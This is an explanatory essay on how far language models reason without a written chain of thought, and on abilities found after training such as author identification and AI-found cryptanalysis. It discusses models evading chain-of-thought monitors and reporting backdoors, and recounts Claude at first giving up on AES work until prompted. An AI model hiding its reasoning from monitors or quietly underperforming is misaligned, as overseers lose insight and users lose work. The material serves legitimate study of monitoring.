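In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts unless they could write out a chain of thought. Gao posted the prediction as a question on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, titled *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*. For the answer to be yes, a model had to be able, by 2026, to add the atomic number of uranium (92) to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (76). The sum is 168. Both numbers are in any encyclopaedia, and GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers in 2020, so the question tested whether a model could recall both numbers and add them before it wrote anything. The model also had to be recognisable as a transformer, because Gao wanted to know what more computing power and data would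 achieve without a new design.

The best models of late 2025 could combine recalled facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro one such question 128 times each, and both got it right every time. Because the question had been public for almost three years and the models might have seen the answer in training, Greenblatt also generated many similar sums, such as an element's atomic number plus the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these right when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% when the prompt included meaningless filler.

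Gao had also posed a harder question, asking for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 got this wrong all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro got it right about 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. On similar generated questions, Gemini scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 7.3%. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction had failed for both questions. The evidence is clear for the sum, but for the harder question it comes from one model, which usually needed filler to succeed.

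### Why the order of the lookups matters

The two facts in Gao's sum don't depend on each other, so the network can look them up at the same time and then add them. To name the element, it must finish the sum before starting the last lookup. Researchers call a question "two-hop" if answering it requires finding one fact and using it to find a second.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine" to explain why combining facts without writing out the steps is difficult. A forward pass goes through the layers once, from first to last, and earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose it stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and John Lennon's spouse in layer 10. By the time the network has identified Lennon, it has already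 passed layer 10, so it can't look up his spouse in that pass. A model that writes a chain of thought avoids the problem, because the next forward pass starts with "John Lennon" in its input.

If models spread their facts evenly over the layers, the first fact a two-hop question needs would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. A model should then correctly answer at least half of the two-hop questions for which it knows both facts, and more if it stores some facts in several layers. Balesni and colleagues found that some models do far worse.

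The researchers invented 693 trios of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on all the individual facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 trios, the training also included two-hop questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 trios.

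The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but all four did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was about as improbable as a city taken from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to put the facts in the right order by training the first fact of each trio into Llama's layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. They also tried rewarding a middle layer for representing the spouse's name. The layer learned to do this for the trios in training but not for new ones.

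Models did combine facts in three other situations:

- When both invented facts appeared together in the same training document, Llama 3 scored above zero. In this case, training can link Russ directly to Showing, so the model may not need the intermediate step.
- When both facts were in the prompt, among facts about ten other trios, Llama 3 again scored above zero without further training.
- When only the first fact was invented and the second came from pretraining, Llama 3 got about 20% right. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala and then had to name Scala's creator.

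The last result is the clearest evidence that a model can link two separately learned facts in a forward pass, because no training text connects the fictional person with Scala's creator. Llama 3 got about 65% of the second facts right when asked for them alone, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

The failures may occur because training teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer and, separately, to read "Hay" as the subject of a question. Later layers may not be able to look anything up from the vector that makes the network output a name. Balesni and colleagues offer this as speculation, and they could not explain why a real second fact makes such a difference. The first version of their paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. The later version has a more cautious title and a more cautious conclusion, that an artificial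 experiment can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Real facts in unlikely combinations

Questions about real facts carry the opposite risk, since a model may have memorised the whole answer. For example, many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together. Greenblatt reduced this risk by combining unrelated facts. One two-hop question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. To answer one three-hop question, a model must take the age at which Alexander Pushkin died, find the US state that joined the union in that position, and name its state flower.

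Greenblatt tested the models with and without filler after the question. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, and the models had to answer immediately after it.

| Correct answers | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, no filler | 46% | 17% |
| Two hops, with filler | 60% | 31% |
| Three hops, no filler | 18% | 5% |
| Three hops, with filler | 34% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones correctly. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Greenblatt suggested that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much.

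Guessing can't explain the higher scores. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The same was true of the intermediate results, so a model could not skip a hop by assuming a likely value. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that is presumably good at guessing, scored very low. Greenblatt also left out phrases that are effectively another name for the answer, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. The two appear together so often that a model hardly needs a separate step to connect them.

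Missing facts do not explain the models' failures. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to its actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. Its actual four-hop score was at or near chance. This looks more like a network running out of layers than a constant risk of error at each hop, although the longer questions also use somewhat different facts.

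To test combining facts separately from recalling them, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop in the prompt, such as a list of Nobel Prize-winning physicists by year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Attention in every layer can read from the prompt, so a fact there is available throughout the forward pass, whereas a fact stored in the parameters may be available in only a few layers. This suggests that a model can follow a chain of lookups in a memorised table such as CRC-32's much more easily once the table is in its context, whether a user supplied it or the model recited it.

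How well a model knows the facts matters too. When Greenblatt kept only question types based on more familiar facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's unexpectedly fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because it is especially good at questions about award winners, which the filtered set left out.

Gemini's figures are less certain than Claude's because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for the model, supplied 20 sample questions, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned without the service reporting it. Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that this had seriously inflated the scores. The near-chance score on four-hop questions supports this low estimate, since written reasoning would have made them easy.

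### How filler came to help

Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions nearly doubled when it was given the numbers from 1 to 300, which are irrelevant to the questions. Earlier models did not benefit from such text. A row of dots did not help LaMDA with word problems in 2022, and tests on other models in 2023 had the same result. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues trained models to use dots in place of a chain of thought on some reasoning tasks. According to Balesni and colleagues, this was difficult for the models to learn and required a particular mixture of training examples with and without written steps.

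As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, recent models benefit from filler without this kind of training. Filler improves factual recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it also helps with mathematics. On a set of fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. A row of dots or Latin placeholder text worked about as well.

Repeating the question has a similar effect. With five copies of the problem, Opus 4.5 also reached 51% on the mathematics set. Five copies raised its score on sums like Gao's from 64.7% to 84.7%, with no sample questions in the prompt. The oldest model known to gain from repetition is Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, so this ability went unreported for well over a year.

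The additional filler tokens themselves seem to help, and not only because they make a prompt look like one that calls for a careful answer. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that the numbers were there to distract it, rather than to give it extra room to work. The change in wording made almost no difference.

The additional tokens presumably work as they do in factual recall, by letting the network do more in parallel, such as running the same lookup at several positions. A transformer processes text from left to right, so it processes the early words of a question without the later ones. Repeating the question probably also helps because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole question.

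### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage longer chains than the models in Greenblatt's tests. Early measurements suggested that, without written reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take people half an hour. Rohan Subramani suspected OpenAI had trained the model on the test problems, so wrote 24 new prompts for *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). Subramani ran each prompt at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens for any answer.

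The prompts in one set use the same chain of facts but start at different points in it. The full chain goes from the city where Albert Einstein was born to the longest river through that city, then to the capital furthest downstream on that river, and then to the inventor that capital's airport is named after. The last step is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

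| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra did better on shorter chains, as expected if it was following the steps. With only 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 62% and 70% may be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops, including some fairly rare facts, and that Sol can handle two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Both failed every time they tried to decode a message in an unfamiliar cipher from only one worked example.

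Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so was no longer inclined to blame leaked test problems. Subramani instead favours an explanation based on Astra's design. Astra is a looped transformer, which means that its vectors go through layers more than once before the model produces a token. In the "Imagine" example, a network that found Lennon in layer 20 could return to layer 10 and look up the spouse. It would also carry back a whole vector, which holds much more information than a written token.

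OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model being more intelligent. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain how the network does more lookups in one pass. The loop explanation fits the evidence well, but that evidence comes from comparing two models that probably differ in many other ways. Comparing looped and ordinary versions of the same model, trained on the same data, would be a much better test.

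### Measuring ability by human solving time

Counting hops works only for questions made of separate lookups. To compare very different tasks, researchers use the time a person needs for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts.

To find the horizon, researchers collect many problems, measure or estimate how long each takes a person, and record which ones the model solves. They then fit a curve of the form

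*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of solving a problem that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off with length. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed this measure for models that can reason in writing and use tools. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20 hours (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*).

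Without written reasoning, the same model's horizon was about 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems, according to Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025). This horizon had been doubling about every nine months. The horizons with and without written reasoning come from different kinds of task, so their ratio of about 80 is only a rough guide to how much written reasoning adds. A model estimated the human solving times in Greenblatt's test, and METR also relied partly on estimates, having timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

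In June 2026, Woodruff and colleagues extended the measure beyond mathematics in *Think Fast*. Their public collection has 31 tests with short answers, including exam questions, puzzles and programming, and six that require longer output. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes, with a range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. Based on results since 2019, they expected horizons without written reasoning to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

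A follow-up from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, concluded that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and almost certainly between 8 minutes and an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's figure for mathematics alone was 30 minutes. If these figures are right, progress was several years ahead of a forecast made three months earlier.

However, the estimate for Astra depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and the collection has too few long problems to show where Astra starts to fail. A curve fitted only to the real results gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but with almost no certainty. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary tests, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

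They defend the assumption by noting that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes, so it would be strange if it could solve two-day problems at once. This is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary tests to add or how long their problems should be. With other choices, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the tests that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low. The evidence for a large improvement over GPT-5.5 is stronger than that for any particular number of minutes, as the raw scores show.

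| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles about patterns | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Hash chains | 4% | 20% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The lookup and hash tests both require steps in sequence, but their results were very different. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. In a hash chain, a model has to calculate a hash and then use each result as the input to the next calculation. It can't skip steps, and an error at any step makes every later result wrong.

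Astra's 20% is clearly better than GPT-5.5's 4%, but Astra still fails on most chains. Calculating the CRC-32 checksum of a phrase involves a similar chain, and the models in Carlini's transcripts that stated a checksum without working it out got it wrong. Perfect scores on chains of lookups therefore don't imply that Astra could calculate a long checksum in a single pass, even if it has memorised the whole table.

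Filler made only a small difference to hash chains. Counting to 1,000 raised Astra's score on them by 4.5 points, while counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points. This is consistent with filler helping mainly with work that the network can do in parallel. On a test of strategic choices with numerical answers, however, counting to just 10 lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

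Astra's horizon also varies widely between tasks. Among the tests that gave a usable figure, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on judging from an AI agent's actions whether it was misbehaving. Subramani adds that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer most of the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong. A horizon of half an hour is therefore an average over a particular collection of tests and doesn't mean that Astra can do any half-hour task without writing out the steps.

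### Reading a model's reasoning

People often read a model's chain of thought to learn how it reached an answer. The text is most informative when the model could not have found the answer without it. Opus 4.5 gets nearly all of Greenblatt's multi-hop questions right with written reasoning, but fewer than a third of even the two-hop ones without it, so it usually needs the written steps on these questions. It can do Gao's sum without written steps, so if it writes "92 + 76" before the answer, this may be how it got there or just an explanation of a result it already had.

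Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written steps gives some idea of how far to trust those steps as a record of its reasoning on a given kind of task. As models manage more steps in a single pass, what they write becomes a less complete record for more tasks. OpenAI accepts this concern in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that when OpenAI told the model to try to get past systems that monitor its reasoning, it could do so, mostly on tasks that need little reasoning.

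Researchers can also work out a limit from a network's design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure from Google DeepMind, which is the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. More layers or loops make this chain longer. The measure describes how many steps a network has room for, but training determines how well the network uses them. Subramani puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 could hardly answer two-hop questions.

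Balesni and colleagues doubt that trivia questions are a good guide to what a monitor would miss. In real tasks, the relevant facts are often in the model's prompt or closely connected in its training data, and models combine such facts much more easily than unrelated ones such as a composer's age and a state flower. The number of hops a model manages on trivia questions may therefore underestimate what it can work out without writing out the steps. They recommend testing the monitoring directly by giving an AI agent a harmful task, having another model read its chain of thought, and counting how often the second model detects the harm.

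## Abilities discovered after training

Developers learn much of what a language model can do by testing it after training. Some of the abilities they find are by-products, while others are close to what the training was meant to produce and are surprising only in their timing. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model was trained on and what its developers wanted, and companies publish little about either. The clearest case is therefore an experiment in which researchers wrote the training documents themselves.

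### Facts that no training document stated

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues asked whether a model could infer a dangerous fact that had been deleted from its training text, using hints scattered across many documents. They tested this by further training finished chat models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on documents that each held one small piece of evidence.

In the best-known test, each training document gave the distance between a known city and an unknown city called only "City 50337". A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, and three distances are usually enough to locate it, but no document combined them or named the city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After training, GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The prompt contained no distances and the model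 wrote no chain of thought, so it must have combined the evidence in its parameters during training.

This was one of five tasks, all built on the same plan:

| Task | What each training document contained | What the model had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance from an unnamed city to a known one | Which city it is |
| Functions | An input and an output of an unknown function | The function's definition in Python |
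| Coins | The result of one coin flip | Whether the coin is biased |
| Mixture of functions | An input and an output from one of two functions, with no names | What the functions are |
| Parity | Whether some hidden zeros and ones add up to an odd or even number | The hidden values |

Some models were trained only on pairs of input and output numbers from simple functions, such as x + 14 or 3x + 2, that had random names like "rkadzu". They could then write a function's definition, calculate inputs from outputs and combine the function with other operations. Detecting a biased coin required averaging over more than a hundred flips, since no single flip can show a bias.

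However, the models often failed. GPT-3.5 never learned to define some of the functions, and success was less likely with smaller models and more complex hidden facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. All the models were much more reliable at predicting further documents of the kind they had trained on than at stating the hidden fact.

The models' ability to calculate a function seems only loosely related to their ability to define it. One of the researchers later compared how well the models defined a function with how well they calculated it for inputs outside the training range, and found a correlation of about 0.16. A model trained on 1.75x calculated it well for inputs between −100 and 100 but badly for inputs below −100. Its attempts at a definition included 1.5x, 2x and 3.5x.

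One plausible explanation for these successes is that the extra training adds only a link between the new name and a representation the model already has, while the ability to put the answer into words comes from pretraining. GPT-3.5 could already talk about Paris and about adding 14, so its network had some internal representation of both. Each training step would slightly strengthen the link that improves the model's predictions. Once that link was strong enough, the model could do with "City 50337" everything it could already do with "Paris".

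The models did substantially worse when the researchers put the same documents in a prompt instead of training the models on them. Testing only what these models could infer from a prompt would therefore have underestimated what they could infer through training.

Nobody trained for this ability in the strictest sense, because the researchers knew every document in the extra training and none contained a question like those in the test. But the researchers already suspected that models could do this and designed the tasks to check.

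### Models that describe their own habits

Later work applied the idea to facts about the model itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a habit without describing it. One model was trained on economic choices that always favoured the riskier option. When asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself as a risk-taker. Another model, trained to write code with security holes, described its code as insecure.

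Researchers gave some models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Even without the trigger in the prompt, these models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but they could not normally write out the trigger.

A model trained on risky choices may describe itself as bold without inspecting its own behaviour. The training may strengthen its link to the general idea of a bold person, just as the distances strengthened a link to Paris, and this link would lead the model both to choose boldly and to describe itself as bold. This explanation is simpler than self-knowledge, but it fits the backdoor result less easily, because the habit was inactive when the model reported it.

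As with the unnamed city, the researchers controlled the extra training, and it contained no self-descriptions. The ability was therefore untrained, at least at this stage, though pretraining text contains many examples of people describing their own habits.

### Recognising an author from a short text

For other abilities, nobody outside the company knows what the relevant training was. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it. The model named Piper. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper's essay about the experience, puts the amount of text needed at 150 words in its subtitle and gives results for several other texts:

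| Unpublished text by Piper | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Report on a pupil's progress | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not given |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not given |

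Piper tried to rule out leaks. The chats were in incognito mode with the memory feature off. A friend got the same answer on another computer, and so did Piper through the API, which carries no personal settings. The prompt for the film review included an instruction not to search the web.

The topic probably helped the model in some cases. Few people write political columns of this kind, and the college essay is about competitive debating, which Piper thinks may have given the model a clue. The film review is better evidence because Piper had never published one.

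Other writers soon tested whether the model could identify them from their prose. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 identified from 1,441 words of one opening chapter, 1,132 words of another and as few as 124 words of a eulogy. Hanania reports in *Can AI Replace Me Already?* that the model needed about 500 words on the *Iliad*, a subject Hanania had never published on.

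All three have published a great deal under their own names. When Piper tried texts by friends who have not, Opus 4.7 failed to identify the writers, though some of its wrong answers were close. Given messages a friend had written in a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. Friends pick up each other's turns of phrase, so the model may have recognised the group's style. Results elsewhere were less impressive. In a thread by mtlynch on the forum Hacker News, one participant concluded from a list of wrong guesses that the model relies heavily on topic and favours very prolific writers.

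These are anecdotes, and people the model fails to identify have little reason to write about it. There seems to be no controlled test of Opus 4.7 with published error rates. A proper test would use texts by many people, including people with no public writing, and count how often the model names the wrong person.

The second figure matters most to anyone who might act on an answer. Suppose a model correctly names 90% of well-known writers, but also names some well-known writer for half of the texts by unknown people. If one text in twenty comes from a well-known writer, out of 1,000 texts the model will name 45 authors correctly and about 480 wrongly. Fewer than one in ten of the names it gives would be right, even though well-known writers who tested it on their own texts would see it succeed 90% of the time.

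Recognising people by their prose is not new. According to the University of Manchester, a method called LambdaG can match or beat complex AI systems at this task by building a profile of a writer's grammar, including punctuation and the use of small words such as "of" and "the". LambdaG needs samples of each candidate's writing. Opus 4.7 was given no candidates or samples, so it had to recall the name from knowledge stored in its weights.

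Author recognition could be a by-product of pretraining, since a model can predict the next word of an essay more easily if it has identified the author. Anthropic does not list this ability among the model's features, and some of the later training seems to work against it. Claude was at first reluctant to identify the author of the college essay, and Piper needed a longer prompt to get an answer.

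Ordinary tests of chat models could miss the ability, partly because most consist of exam questions and programming tasks. This reluctance could also hide it, since a tester who asked for an author's name might get a polite refusal and record it as a failure. The ability therefore fits two of the four senses of "emergent", because nobody seems to have trained for it and few people had noticed it before users drew it out.

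Some of this ability may also be new. A week before Piper's tests, the previous version, Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer, but one wrong answer isn't enough to measure how much the model had improved. SFist (2026) reports that ChatGPT also identified Piper some of the time.

The models' explanations did not help show how they identify the author. Claude justified one answer by saying that effective altruists, whose movement Piper has written about, famously love the film in the review. Piper doubts that they do. She guesses that the models pick up tiny habits of style and then invent a chain of deductions to explain how they reached the name.

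### A faster attack on a signature scheme

Computers can check many of the results of cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes. In July 2026, Anthropic announced two results in this field that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Neither result affects any system in use.

The first concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key signs a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. HAWK is a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review.

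HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid, called a nontrivial automorphism, could use it to attack the scheme. Whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that could be found efficiently was unknown until Mythos found one. For HAWK-256, the small version, this reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover the private key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original level of security, which would remove much of its appeal.

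The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

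### How the structure of the S-box helped against AES

The second result concerns AES, the most widely used block cipher, which NIST adopted in 2001. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. In each round, it replaces every byte using the S-box, its table of 256 bytes, then moves and mixes the bytes and combines them with part of the key by XOR. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos set out to improve a 2013 attack on seven rounds that took about 2⁹⁹ steps.

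Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, explain the method, which cryptographers had been refining since 2008:

1. The attacker obtains the encryptions of 256 messages that differ in only one byte, which takes every possible value.
2. Four rounds in the middle of the cipher turn these messages into a list of 256 bytes, one from each. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ conceivable lists, but a few bytes of internal state determine the list, so only a tiny fraction can occur. The attacker calculates these in advance and stores them in a huge lookup table.
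3. The attacker guesses the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds and works out what the middle list would be if the guess were right.
4. If that list is in the table, the guess is very probably right. If not, it is certainly wrong.

Each additional guessed key byte multiplies the number of guesses by 256. In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir noticed that one of the bytes only changes the order of the list. They stored how often each value occurs, which is the same in any order, so they no longer had to guess that byte. The 2013 attack still required guessing nine other bytes.

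Mythos removed one of the nine bytes. This byte acts at the far end of the middle rounds, on the other side of an S-box, the substitution table in AES. If the table were arbitrary, the byte's effect would be irregular, and the attacker would have to try all 256 values. But the designers of AES built the table from a rule. Each entry is the inverse of its index in a number system with 256 elements, with its bits then mixed in a fixed way. In hexadecimal, for example, the inverse of 53 is CA, and the mixing turns CA into ED, so entry 53 is ED.

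Because of this rule, the unknown byte changes the list in a regular way, and a suitable calculation can cancel it. XOR gives a simple example. If an attacker sees *a* XOR *k* and *b* XOR *k* with the same unknown *k*, XORing the two gives *a* XOR *b*, which does not depend on *k*. The inverse in the S-box makes the real case harder. Mythos found a "fingerprint" of the list, built from ratios of sums of powers, that is the same for every value of the byte, and named the idea the Möbius Bridge. A second fingerprint cancels the byte by converting each list to a standard form.

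Guessing one byte fewer reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256. At first this gained nothing, because fingerprinting each table entry took about half a million lookups. Further shortcuts reduced this to about 400. The whole attack now takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, depending on how one counts, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster than before.

The attack works on seven of the ten AES rounds and is purely theoretical, since the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. It does not break full AES, against which the best known attacks of this type save only about two bits of work compared with trying every key.

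A model that had only memorised the S-box's 256 values could still encrypt by looking them up, but the new attack depends on the rule that generates them.

An attack of 2⁸⁹ steps is too long to run, so Nasr and Carlini checked it in parts. They proved that a correct guess always produces a match, and had a computer check a proof that wrong guesses rarely do. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with four 6-bit cells instead of sixteen bytes. Mythos found the attack in about a week, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right.

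### Getting a model to try

At first Claude would not work on AES. Early runs ended with messages that the cipher was "just genuinely hard" and that there was nothing easy to find. Anthropic's researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and don't try, so they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its team of agents to ask for original ideas, and soon had some for six-round AES.

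The researcher next suggested seven rounds. Over the following three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none containing any mathematics. The researcher first asked for new attacks instead of simple ones, then told Claude not to switch to a different cipher, and finally repeated that the goal was proper research, not easy findings. The Möbius Bridge appeared three days later. Claude had written about a billion tokens by the time it had refined the attack.

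The model's pessimism may have come from its training text, in which cryptographers have for 25 years described AES as extremely hard to attack. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. This is an unusually clear example of a hidden ability, because the prompts that helped elicit it offered encouragement but no technical help. However, the elicitation also included software for running experiments and a budget of about $100,000, which is far more than most tests allow.

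Anthropic calls both attacks "expected results" in the sense that the NIST competition exists to find weaknesses in candidates and the AES result extends a long series of similar papers. The phrase doesn't mean that Anthropic had expected its model to find them. The company writes that language models went in one year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

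Anthropic also attributes the results to the same abilities that had let models solve open problems in mathematics. Developers train models to be good at mathematics and programming, but Anthropic does not say whether it trained Mythos on cryptanalysis in particular. The ability is therefore best described as an early and perhaps unplanned result of training in related skills, which makes it less surprising than a model recognising a journalist by her prose.

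### Testing models on many schemes

Two successes chosen for publication are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on 191 tasks, most of them from four NIST competitions. For each task, the model receives the source code of a scheme and must write a program that attacks it, for example by recovering the key or forging a message. The test then runs the program against the scheme with fresh random keys, and the attack either succeeds or fails.

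Five models took part: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, and the open Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Schemes | Number of schemes | Successful attacks per model |
|---|---|---|
| Practical attack already published | 49 | 32 to 42 |
| No practical attack known, full strength | 142 | 6 to 12 |
| The same 142 schemes, in weakened versions | Several versions of each | 24 to 61 |

GLM-5.2 scored lowest on the 49 schemes with known attacks, and Mythos 5 scored highest. When models failed, they had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before they had a working program. Since the attacks are in the literature, a high score could partly reflect memory. Fluri and colleagues read the models' work and found that many of their attacks differed from the published ones.

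The second row is more surprising because nobody had published a practical attack for the models to recall. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme for encrypting messages and protecting them from tampering. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. Some other successes were less impressive, because the model exploited how the code handled a security detail that the specification had left vague.

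Scores on the weakened versions need more caution. Fluri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 propose the weaker settings for many schemes. This sometimes introduced a flaw that made the version far easier to attack than intended, and models exploited it.

The benchmark also contains harder targets, including AES with seven rounds, for which the known attacks are too slow to run. An automatic test can't measure progress on these because it can confirm only attacks that it can run, so it would have given the Möbius Bridge no credit. It could, however, confirm an attack like the one Mythos Preview found on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. That attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier one needed 2⁸⁶ steps.

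### Protein design without a specialised model

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Researchers usually use specialised AI models to design a new protein that will attach to a chosen target. One model proposes a shape, another finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and others predict whether the result will attach to the target.

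General-purpose models had already learned to operate protein-design tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found in mid-2026 that OpenAI's model excelled at protein-design workflows. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) put the working knowledge for a design project into a single prompt and had Claude run the project. The prompt did not specify where on the target the protein should attach or what the protein should look like.

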